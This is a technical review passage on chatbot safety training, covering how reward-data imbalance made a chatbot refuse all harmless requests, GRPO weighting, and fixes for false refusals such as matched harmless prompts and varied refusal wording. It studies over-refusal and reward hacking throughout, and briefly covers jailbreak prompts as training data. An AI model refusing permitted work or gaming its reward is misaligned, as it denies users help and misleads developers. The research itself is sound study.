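As a simplified example of how the imbalance could affect the scores, suppose the reward model scores an answer only by whether it is a refusal, regardless of the request. Refusals win three out of four comparisons with other kinds of answer, so the best fit scores them log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. With equal numbers of good and bad refusals, the best fit would score refusals the same as other answers, and the reward model could reduce its loss only by taking the request into account.

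The actual reward model took some account of the request, but on harmless requests it gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. Suppose refusing a harmful request scores 3 points more than complying, and refusing a harmless one scores 0.1 points less than helping. If half the requests are harmful, a chatbot that refuses everything scores only 0.05 points per request below a perfect one, while a chatbot that answers everything scores 1.5 below. Mu and colleagues say the small gap between scores on harmless requests made the reward easier to "hack", meaning to earn a high score through behaviour the developers didn't want.

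### The repair and what it left behind

For every harmless request, the researchers replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. This added examples of bad refusals without adding requests, so the safety share stayed at 1%. A second chatbot trained on the repaired data no longer refused everything.

But it was still overcautious. Members of the research team compared its answers with those of a chatbot trained only for helpfulness and one trained with rule-based rewards, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer.

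| Training | Answers with disallowed content | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Repaired human safety data | 0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The figures for disallowed content probably understate how often the chatbots gave disallowed answers to harmful requests. They seem to be percentages of all 353 test requests, of which 283 were harmless and 70 harmful, because the published margins of error fit that total. The helpfulness-only chatbot's 6.4% would then be about 22 answers, or 32% of the harmful requests if none came from harmless ones. That is close to the 30.7% an automatic grader found for the same chatbot in a separate test on 790 unsafe requests from real conversations. In that second test, the rate was 4.0% with rule-based rewards and 0.2% with the repaired human data.

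The chatbot trained on repaired data refused only 4.5% of 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, so a developer who relied on that test would have thought it was only slightly too cautious. The stock refusals may partly explain why it remained so cautious, because a reward model can learn to penalize 50 particular phrasings without learning that refusing any harmless request is bad. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

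### Rules in place of comparisons

Rule-based rewards add a second score to that of the reward model:

total reward = reward model's score + [sum of weight × probability over all statements]

The statements are simple claims about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each is true. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of known quality to each request and penalised any case where a better answer did not score at least one point higher than a worse one.

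The rules classify any refusal of a harmless request as unacceptable, so this method doesn't depend on annotators happening to include an example of one. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot is penalised whenever it writes such a refusal. The researchers needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. In a smaller chatbot, adding the rules to the reward model trained on repaired human data reduced false refusals by 16 percentage points.

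A weak grader can bring the imbalance back. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 5% of comparisons for requests that called for a brief refusal, but in 33% for requests that called for an answer. With the largest grader, the rates were 0.3% and 1.5%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders also refused more harmless requests. Setting the rules' weights by hand instead of fitting them generally increased false refusals too, though it could make the chatbot safer.

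### Changing the mix of requests

Mu and colleagues also varied the requests used in reinforcement learning while keeping the rules the same. They describe these results mainly as trends. Changing the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and false refusals.

Increasing the share of safety-related requests made the chatbot safer and raised false refusals only slightly. The style of its refusals improved most. In supervised fine-tuning, a larger safety share has often raised false refusals much more. One likely reason is that the safety-related requests here included about as many to answer as to refuse, so a larger share also gave the chatbot more practice in answering.

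Requests that called for a sympathetic refusal were originally about a quarter as common in training as requests the chatbot should answer, and it handled them poorly. Making the two types about equally common improved the style of these refusals without harming the other safety measures.

Even the 1-to-1 ratio of requests to refuse and requests to answer was approximate. Human annotators labeled 2,679 requests of each kind, but the automatic labels used for the rule-based rewards marked 2,537 to refuse briefly and 2,855 to answer. The annotators disagreed with about 15% of the automatic "answer" labels. For those requests, the rules rewarded answers that the annotators thought the chatbot should not give in full, which may have contributed to the higher rate of disallowed content.

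### How a group of answers balances itself

For mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct, so developers don't need a reward model. A common algorithm for such tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates the answer's weight in training:

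weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive weight raises an answer's probability and a negative weight lowers it. If a share p of the answers is correct, the group average is p. Correct answers differ from the average by 1 − p and wrong ones by −p, so the variance is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

The standard deviation is the square root of this, which gives

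- weight of each success = √((1 − p)/p)
- weight of each failure = −√(p/(1 − p))

Suppose one answer in ten is correct. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is √0.09, or 0.3. The success gets a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each failure gets −0.1/0.3 = −0.33. The nine failures together have a weight of −3, which balances the success.

| Success rate | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure | Total for successes, group of 10 | Total for failures, group of 10 |
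|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | −0.33 | 3 | −3 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that the total effective weights of positive and negative examples are equal at every success rate, whether the ratio of positive to negative examples is 1:9 or 9:1. Developers who use KTO have to set this balance by hand. With plain rewards of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, the total weights would be proportional to the numbers of successes and failures, so failures would dominate early in training and successes later.

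GRPO instead changes the weight of each answer as the model improves. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes how training strongly reinforces rare successes when the model usually fails, and strongly penalises rare failures when it usually succeeds.

Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. The positive and negative totals still match, because the division scales both equally, but rare successes count for less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the weights shrink by nearly a factor of 3 in a group of eight answers.

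Giving good and bad answers equal total weight doesn't guarantee that they affect the model equally. *ASymPO* (2026) examines asynchronous training, in which an older copy of the model wrote the answers. The current model may assign very different probabilities to the good and bad answers, in which case their contributions to the loss no longer cancel and training can become unstable.

### Groups that teach nothing

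If the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the group's average, which is 0 or 1 respectively. The standard deviation is then zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. As a result, every answer gets a weight of zero and the group has no effect on training.

For a group of G answers with success rate p, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the combined size of the weights as 2G√(p(1 − p)). This is zero at success rates of 0% and 100% and largest at 50%, so problems that are very easy or very hard for the model contribute little. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight answers will all be wrong in 43% of cases. At a success rate of 1%, that rises to 92%. Larger groups make this less likely. With 64 answers and a success rate of 10%, only about one group in a thousand contains no success.

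The same arithmetic would make it hard for GRPO to fix a chatbot that always refuses. Suppose all eight answers to a harmless request are refusals, and the reward is 1 for helping and 0 for refusing. Each answer's weight is then zero, so the chatbot learns nothing from them.

A reward model's scores would rarely be exactly equal, but the differences might be too small to be useful. If four refusals score 2.01 and four score 1.99, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them weights of 1 and −1. Four correct and four wrong answers would get the same weights, so the chatbot would train as strongly on a trivial difference between refusals as on the difference between right and wrong. To avoid this, the developer would have to include some helpful answers, for example by first fine-tuning the chatbot until it sometimes helps.

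### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of positive and negative examples. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition problems, with the model generating eight answers to each. One version learned only from its correct answers and another only from its wrong ones. A third, weighted version learned from both, but with the reward for correct answers multiplied by 0.1.

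They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers was correct. With one attempt, this is ordinary accuracy. With 256 attempts, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, which depends on the variety of its answers. The table shows results on the MATH test problems and the 2025 AIME. The training problems also came from MATH.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
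|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, successes weighted by 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on failures alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points. It also preserved the variety that training on successes reduced. After training on successes alone, the model did worse on MATH than before this training when given four or more attempts. The AIME differences are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so 53.3% and 56.7% are one problem apart.

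A second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode turned off. Training on failures raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it already achieved with thinking mode on, while training on successes did not improve it. The researchers conclude that penalising failures refines what a model can already do instead of teaching it something new.

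The gradient helps explain why this worked. When the model writes a token with probability p and the answer turns out to be wrong, the push against that token is 1 − p. Since the model writes the token only a fraction p of the time, the average push is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Training on the model's own failures therefore does little damage to near-certain tokens, such as punctuation, and only weakly suppresses answers the model would hardly ever write.

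As with the unlikelihood loss, the method depends on the model's other likely tokens being good. Zhu and colleagues studied mainly Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. They found that training on failures alone noticeably reduced performance after hundreds of updates, while the weighted version did not. A small amount of positive reinforcement therefore seems necessary in longer training.

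### Learning from stored answers

Generating new answers throughout training takes a lot of computation, so developers often reuse old ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows why this makes negative examples dangerous. When a model trains on answers it has just generated, a bad answer stops appearing as it becomes improbable, but a stored one stays in the data, so training can keep lowering its probability without limit. In the paper's experiment, Llama 3 8B improved at first when trained on stored answers to grade-school mathematics problems with plain rewards of 1 and −1, then began producing mostly unusable output.

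Their method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), multiplies the push on each bad answer by

min(1, current probability / probability when written).

In TOPR, if a bad answer had a probability of 0.04 when the model wrote it and has 0.004 now, its update is scaled down to a tenth. Good answers always receive the full update, so the model can still learn one that has become improbable. With TOPR, the model kept improving throughout training and did better than with PPO or DPO. Training only on the correct answers was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy.

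Le Roux and colleagues then varied the balance by subtracting a constant c from every reward. A correct answer gets a weight of 1 − c and a wrong one a weight of 1 + c, so if a share p of the answers is correct, the effective share of positive examples is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)].

For example, if 10% of the answers are correct and c is −0.8, each correct answer has a weight of 1.8 and each wrong one 0.2. The two classes then contribute equally (0.18 each), so the effective share is 50%.

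The researchers tested effective shares from 1% to 100% on two sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%. For both sets, accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10–20%, where the wrong answers had four to nine times as much total weight as the correct ones. Accuracy fell markedly above 50%. The push on a wrong answer shrinks as the answer becomes less probable, so the balance over the whole of training favours wrong answers less than these starting weights do.

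Accuracy was slightly higher when the share was set by the actual mix of answers rather than by adjusting c. Another experiment built on this by keeping only one correct answer per problem and filling the rest of the data with wrong ones. Accuracy on grade-school problems was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for answers sampled uniformly. The approach worked less well early in training on harder problems, where correct answers were scarce and each one mattered more. The quality of the wrong answers may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, as more informative negatives.

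Other work on stored answers gives the opposite advice. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes AsymRE, a method from Meta that subtracts slightly less than the average reward to favour good answers. If 10% of answers are correct, subtracting 0.05 instead of 0.1 gives the successes about twice the total weight of the failures. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) argues that another model's mistakes aren't particularly worth learning from, and shows that subtracting less than the average amounts to adding some imitation of the stored answers.

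The two recommendations may be compatible. AsymRE doesn't taper the push against bad answers, so giving them less weight is its main protection against collapse. TOPR's taper provides that protection, so it can give bad answers more weight.

### Longer training and the disagreement over failures

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (July 2026) casts doubt on the idea that emphasising failures preserves variety. For the paper, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. They kept GRPO's total weight for successes and varied the total for failures.

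Giving successes more weight quickly reduced the models' entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When failures got more weight, entropy stayed high and the models improved quickly at first. But the reward later declined and the models solved fewer problems within 100 attempts, so high entropy did not guarantee useful variety.

Decugis and colleagues attribute the decline to the variety among failed programs. Correct programs have a lot in common, so their updates reinforce each other in several respects. Updates from failed programs largely cancel, except for what the failures share, so the model mostly learns to avoid tokens that aren't code. This one adjustment made up 78–96% of the change in the output layer in the versions that emphasised failures, compared with about 61% under balanced weights.

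Training length probably explains much of the conflict with Zhu and colleagues, whose own failures-only model got worse over longer training. The two papers still suggest opposite schedules. Zhu and colleagues propose failures-only training as a possible warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. Decugis and colleagues start with equal weights and increase the weight on failures, up to about 3.3 times, once entropy falls below a target. Their schedule also focuses on hard problems early in training. With it, the smaller model reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 updates earlier than with the best fixed weighting, and the larger model did so 2,000 updates earlier.

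Researchers also disagree about what positive and negative examples do. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tracked short word sequences and found that positive examples strengthen sequences from earlier correct answers, while negative examples encourage new sequences. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues almost the reverse, that positive examples maintain useful uncertainty and negative examples remove the unhelpful kind.

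### From checkable answers to conversation

The formula for group-normalised weights applies to any task with rewards of 0 and 1. The benefits of emphasising failures are harder to generalise, because nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, tested positive and negative examples on open-ended medical questions at the Chinese company Baidu. Answers to such questions aren't simply right or wrong, so they scored each answer on its format, its word overlap with a reference answer, its relevance and the quality of its reasoning. Answers that scored at or above their group's average served as positive examples and the rest as negative ones. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on one of their two test sets, on scales from 0 to 1.

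| Training | Word overlap | Relevance | Reasoning, rated by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Negative examples only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| Both (GRPO) | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |

Training on positive examples reduced entropy and training on negative ones maintained it, as in mathematics. But training on negative examples alone gave by far the worst reasoning score. On the other test set, the three methods were closer together, and training on negative examples alone again gave the lowest reasoning score.

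Zeng and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving negative examples about five times the weight of positive ones. On the second test set, this raised word overlap from 0.301 to between 0.335 and 0.337. The comparison omits the reasoning score, on which negative examples had done worst. Two of the paper's tables also give different word overlap for ordinary GRPO (0.301 and 0.312), so part of the gain may be noise. A weight of 5 on negative examples produced the highest reward of all settings, but the reward fluctuated considerably late in training. Zeng and colleagues report that their own method, which varies the weight on positive examples with the model's entropy, beats fixed weights.

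Zhu and colleagues point out another obstacle to transferring their results. A wrong sum is wrong regardless of the model's other answers, but scores from a reward model are often compared with the average of a batch, so a decent answer becomes a negative example if the others happen to be better. Training that emphasises negatives would then suppress many acceptable answers.

The effect of penalising an answer in safety training also depends on which other answers gain the probability it loses. When a strong mathematics model is steered away from a wrong solution, its next most likely attempt has a fair chance of being right. When a chatbot is penalised for answering a harmful request, its next most likely answer may be the same instructions in different words. If the chatbot is already cautious, that answer may instead be a refusal, and the habit of refusing could then spread to harmless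 requests. The experiments on failures-only training measured neither violation rates nor false refusal rates, so they can't show which outcome is more likely.

Producing one correct solution in 256 attempts is useful when software can pick it out, but a chatbot user usually sees a single answer. Variety can also be a liability when requests are harmful. If a chatbot gives a disallowed answer 1% of the time, someone who repeats the request 256 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one.

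## Why refusals spread to harmless requests, and the examples that prevent it

The OpenAI chatbot that refused every harmless request was trained on reward data that seldom marked a refusal as the wrong answer. Supervised safety training often has a similar gap, with hardly any examples of answering a harmless request that sounds harmful. In such data, a request's wording can predict a refusal just as accurately as its harmfulness does.

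### Cues that predict a refusal

Suppose a training set has 100 harmful requests with refusals and 900 everyday requests with answers. Sixty of the harmful requests contain the word "kill", and none of the everyday ones do. A model that refuses whenever "kill" appears makes no mistakes on those 60 requests, so its loss on them can be as low as if it had learned to refuse because they are harmful, as the developer intended. If the developer replaces 60 everyday requests with harmless ones about killing a Python process or killing time, only half of the requests containing "kill" are paired with refusals, while all the harmful ones still are. A topic, a polite opening or a style of writing can become a cue for refusal in the same way.

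*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the spread with the learning dynamics of Ren and Sutherland. Training a model on one prompt also changes its response to others. For the first token of an answer, which largely decides whether the answer is a refusal, the effect is roughly

effect on another prompt ∝ similarity of the two prompts × (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model already gives to the token it is learning. Two prompts are similar in this sense if the same change in the parameters would make a refusal more likely for both.

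The researchers estimated this similarity in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 25 prompts of each kind. Harmful and borderline prompts were highly similar throughout safety training, so each refusal the model learned for a harmful prompt also made it more likely to refuse borderline ones. Even ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form, reached a refusal probability of about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

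The formula also suggests why everyday data do little to stop refusals from spreading. In an invented example, an everyday request has a similarity of 0.1 to some borderline prompt, and the model already answers it with a probability of 0.999. Training on it pushes against refusing the borderline prompt with a strength of 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. A closely matched harmless prompt might have a similarity of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, which gives a push of 0.4, as much as 4,000 everyday requests.

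### A few matched prompts against many generic ones

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the cues in the training data. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, changing only what was needed to make it harmless. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. Whatever the two versions share can act as a cue, or refusal trigger.

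A version of Llama 3 8B without its usual safeguards refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless data carried four times the weight of the refusals in the loss, the model still refused 71%. With the same weighting, it refused 45% of looser rewrites, which could drop any of the original details. Refusals thus spread most to the requests that most resembled the training data, but they also spread to many that were less similar.

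The remedy was to train on the rewritten requests paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, while keeping the harmful training data the same.

| Harmless training data | Chat requests refused | School mathematics refused | Borderline prompts refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
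| Before safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 generic examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better on every kind of harmless request. Xue and colleagues write that these examples brought refusals below the starting level, but the table shows refusals above it. A second model gave much the same pattern.

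However, the result with generic data is strange, because a model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary answers shouldn't refuse nearly all school mathematics problems. Bianchi and colleagues' models kept their general ability with a similar amount of general data. The generic data probably had unusually little influence in this experiment, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other training mixes.

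Another comparison in the paper avoids this problem because it varies only how closely the harmless prompts match the harmful ones. The model refused 21% of chat requests with the closest rewrites, 55% with rewrites that could drop a single detail, and 60% with the loosest. As the matching loosened, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell from 8% to about 4%, so close matching made the model more helpful but slightly less safe.

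Safety declined more in reinforcement learning. The model refused 67% of one set of harmless prompts when trained with generic data and 18% when trained with matched examples, but the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 8% to 25% on the test used in the table. All these figures come from searching for refusal phrases, which is error-prone.

### The effect of a stock refusal

Both the prompts and the answers in the safety data matter. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim split each safety answer into a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow it. They trained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only which parts of the safety answers they kept, and then repeated the experiment with more safety data. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer fully.

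| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 65% | 30% |

Using eight times as much safety data left false refusals almost unchanged when the answers gave only reasons, but raised them by 32 points when the answers gave only the stock refusal. A share of safety data that does harm in one data set may therefore be harmless in another with differently worded answers. Giving only reasons didn't fully protect every model, though, and Qwen2.5 7B's failures still rose from 29% to 44%, averaged over two sets of harmless prompts.

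Training on reasons alone reduced safety only slightly. With 256 examples, the reasons-only version of Llama complied with 6% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 2% for the version trained on whole answers. With 2,048 examples, the figures were 0% and 1%. A control with one-sentence reasons gave similar results, so answer length doesn't explain the difference.

When the reason for a refusal named the requested action, the failure rate on harmless prompts was 20%, compared with 34% when the reason was a vague one about "this kind of behaviour". A vague reason would fit any request that sounds dangerous, so it doesn't tie the refusal to what is wrong with the particular request.

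The position of the stock refusal also mattered, since moving it from the beginning of the answer to the end lowered the failure rate from 61% to 40%. A model that opens with a refusal has only the request to base it on. If the model writes its reasons first, it has already identified what is wrong with the request, or failed to find anything wrong, before it reaches the refusal.

Two further tests show that part of the problem is repetition. When every set of reasons began with "Thank you for asking!", which is not a refusal, the model still failed on 56% of the harmless prompts. When 15 differently worded refusals replaced the usual ones, it failed on 45%. The model seems to link a fixed opening to a whole category of sensitive-looking requests, which it learns to recognise by their surface features.

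The most direct test of the cue explanation used five words. In each version of the data, answers included a stock refusal only if the harmful request contained one particular word, as about 51 of the 256 did. The other answers gave only reasons. The researchers then gave the model 50 harmless requests for each word.

| Word | Answered, no stock refusals in training | Answered, stock refusals for this word | Answered, stock refusals for another word |
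|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For each word, the drop was largest when that word had the stock refusals, as the cue explanation predicts. The effect for "kill" was three requests out of 50, so it could be chance. Most of the drop for "money" occurred whichever word had the stock refusals, so some refusals also spread through something other than the word itself.

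### Hard adversarial prompts with and without harmless counterparts

A jailbreak is a harmful request worded to get past a chatbot's safety training. Developers want to train on the jailbreaks that work best, but these also have the most distinctive style, and the model can learn to treat that style as a cue to refuse. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, from May 2026, measures the effect of training a model on such prompts with and without harmless prompts in the same style.

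Gupta, Shah and Zhang took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and had two Llama models each answer every prompt 64 times. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers defined a prompt's hardness for a model as the share of that model's answers judged harmful. They dropped prompts that never produced a harmful answer, since there was nothing to correct, and the handful that always did, since there was no safe answer to imitate. That left 2,388 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,488 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

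The researchers trained each model on the hardest half of its harmful prompts, paired with safe answers the model had written. For comparison, they trained another copy on a random half. In two mixed versions, they alternated these prompts one for one with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers from the same model. They kept the harmful prompts and their order the same, so the mixed versions differed from the unmixed ones only in the added harmless examples.

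The violation rates below are for WildJailbreak's test prompts. The two figures in each refusal column come from two separate sets of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

| Training | 8B: violations | 8B: false refusals | 3B: violations | 3B: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22%, 20% | 20.1% | 14%, 22% |
| Hardest half alone | 2.1% | 84%, 80% | 1.1% | 90%, 94% |
| Random half alone | 3.1% | 79%, 74% | 0.9% | 91%, 92% |
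| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49%, 51% | 3.4% | 66%, 72% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30%, 40% | 6.8% | 52%, 54% |

Training on harmful prompts alone nearly eliminated violations, but the models refused 74–94% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised these refusals by at most 10 percentage points, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the main cause. Adding the harmless prompts to the harmful ones lowered these refusals to 30–72% but raised violations by 2 to 6 points. It also reduced refusals of ordinary harmless prompts from 32–55% to 14–19%.

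A refuse-to-comply ratio of 1 to 1 still left false refusals well above their starting level. Every kind of training also raised the sum of the two error rates, false refusals and compliance with harmful prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak, the sum was 34% at the start, 86% after training on the hardest half alone, 54% with mixing, and 38% with the random half and mixing. The training made the models more cautious but, if both kinds of error count equally, no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the same style.

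One likely reason is that the harmful and harmless prompts, though equal in number, didn't have equal weight in training. The researchers chose harmful prompts that the model often got wrong, but didn't choose harmless prompts that way. By a rough estimate from the published distribution, the larger model gave harmful answers to the hardest half of the harmful prompts nearly 40% of the time. It refused 17.5% of its attempts at the harmless prompts, but the researchers had to drop the 9% of prompts that it refused all four times, and its refusal rate on the rest was only about 9%. The training data therefore contained far more errors to correct on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and it lacked the harmless prompts that the model most needed to learn to answer.

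This would also explain why the random half gave fewer false refusals under mixing. The model went wrong on those prompts only about a fifth of the time, so training on them pushed it less strongly towards refusing. The researchers suggest instead that the broader selection taught the model finer distinctions. Adding harmless prompts that the model usually refuses, paired with helpful answers from another source, would help decide between the two explanations.

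Choosing the hardest prompts lowered violations under mixing by about 3 points in each model, but false refusals were 11 to 19 points higher in the larger model. On a second safety test, the larger model's violations rose slightly, from 3.2% to 4.4%, after training on the random half with mixing. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, and the researchers set the cutoff at half of the prompts after looking at the hardness scores. They tested only a 1 to 1 ratio.

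### Collections of borderline prompts

Matched prompts take a lot of work to write, so researchers have built collections that developers can add to their own data. CoCoNot, which Brahman, Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, covers requests that a chatbot should decline for various reasons, including some it can't fulfil. Its contrast set contains 379 prompts that resemble those requests but that a chatbot should answer. These were written from handmade examples with GPT-4's help and checked by people and models.

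The contrast set has become a fairly easy test. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, models with conventional safety training answered 87–94% of the contrast set's prompts, but only 34–72% of the borderline prompts in OR-Bench, a larger machine-written collection.

*FalseReject* provides harder prompts, with answers to train on. One model writes a prompt that sounds dangerous but isn't, and a second judges whether it is really safe. Other models then try to answer it, and the prompt is kept only if at least one of them refuses and a final check confirms that it is harmless. This selects for the mistakes that existing chatbots make, which the harmless half of the self-mined data lacked. The dataset has about 15,000 training prompts in 44 categories and 1,100 test prompts that people have checked.

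Each training answer separates the safe readings of the prompt from the unsafe ones, helps with the safe ones and explains the concern about the rest, so none is a plain refusal. The researchers trained several models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from the collection, which made up about 10% of the total.

In models without step-by-step reasoning, training on the collection reduced unhelpful refusals and left safety about the same or slightly better. The gains were much larger on the collection's own test than elsewhere. For Llama 3 8B, the share of acceptable answers rose from 57% to 99% on that test, but from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench. The training answers all have the same structure, so part of the larger gain may come from learning the format.

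Llama 3 8B, trained only on general reasoning data, gave acceptable answers to 17% of the harmful requests in one test. After it also trained on 1,300 harmless prompts with careful answers, none of which were outright refusals, the figure rose to 100%. The scoring partly explains this result, since a model that always gives cautious partial answers can score nearly 100% on harmful and harmless requests alike, even if users would have preferred direct answers to the harmless ones.

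### Using the refusal as a negative example

A developer can also use preference pairs to penalise false refusals directly. In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) gave a safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters a large set of borderline prompts from OR-Bench and collected the 2,013 that it wrongly refused. They paired each refusal, as the negative example, with a helpful answer from GPT-4o as the positive one. They added 166 pairs on harmful prompts, with a safe answer preferred to an unsafe one, and trained the model with DPO.

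False refusals fell from 45.2% to 15.0% on 1,319 unseen borderline prompts, or about 400 fewer refusals. The violation rate on 655 harmful prompts rose from 1.5% to 2.1%, or about four more unsafe answers. The training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on other requests. On XSTest, where the false refusal rate was already low, it fell only from 7.2% to 6.0%.

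The pairs contained 12 requests the model should answer for every one it should refuse, yet safety hardly changed. That ratio suited a model that had already been trained on 20,000 safety examples and mostly made one kind of mistake, but it would be a poor guide for a model with no safety training.

Karaman and colleagues also found that the safety answers themselves affected refusals at the earlier, supervised stage. The model refused 94.4% of borderline prompts when trained with 2,000 safety answers from GPT-3.5, but 45.2% when trained with 20,000 from GPT-4o, at a similar level of safety. They attribute the improvement to GPT-4o's more detailed, context-specific reasons. This agrees with the experiments on stock refusals, since ten times as many examples caused fewer refusals when their explanations were better.

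### Separating the prompts before teaching refusals

Refusals may spread because the model represents harmful and borderline prompts alike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage before safety training to separate these representations. It takes 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, and applies a contrastive loss to the model's hidden states at a middle layer. The loss pulls together the states for prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those for different kinds, with more force on pairs the model distinguishes poorly. The model then goes through ordinary supervised safety training on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

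The useful comparison is with a model whose safety training simply mixed in the same 250 borderline prompts. The table shows false refusals on OR-Bench rather than XSTest because the XSTest prompts appeared in the training data.

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 28% | 66% | 41% |
| Borderline prompts mixed in | 31% | 47% | 41% |
| Contrastive stage first | 17% | 29% | 15% |

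Plain mixing helped only one model. The borderline prompts it used were matched to XSTest's own unsafe prompts, not to the harmful requests in the training data, and there were four refusals for each borderline prompt. The experiment by Xue and colleagues suggests that borderline prompts written to match the refused requests would have worked better, so this was a weak version of the simpler remedy.

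The contrastive stage kept safety within 2 points of ordinary training in the two larger models and improved it by 9 points in the smallest, but it lowered quality. A judge model rated the larger models' answers above those of conventionally trained ones in only 46% of comparisons, and Llama's score on one knowledge test fell from 45% to 39%.

### A boundary inside one topic

Some deployments need a narrower rule than "refuse harmful requests". A civics tutor, for example, may have to refuse to write targeted propaganda while still explaining an election. *Safety for Whom?* tests such a rule on political requests, using Qwen3 8B. In its most cautious version, training on political refusals alone raised the model's false refusal rate on XSTest from 2% to 74%, although few XSTest prompts involve politics.

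The researchers rewrote harmful training prompts as harmless ones on the same subject and added about 5,000 of them to training that included about 32,000 harmful prompts. On 1,539 unseen harmless prompts close to the boundary, false refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The combined rate of false refusals and failures to refuse harmful prompts fell from 41% to 16%, so the model had become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, unlike the models in the jailbreak experiment.

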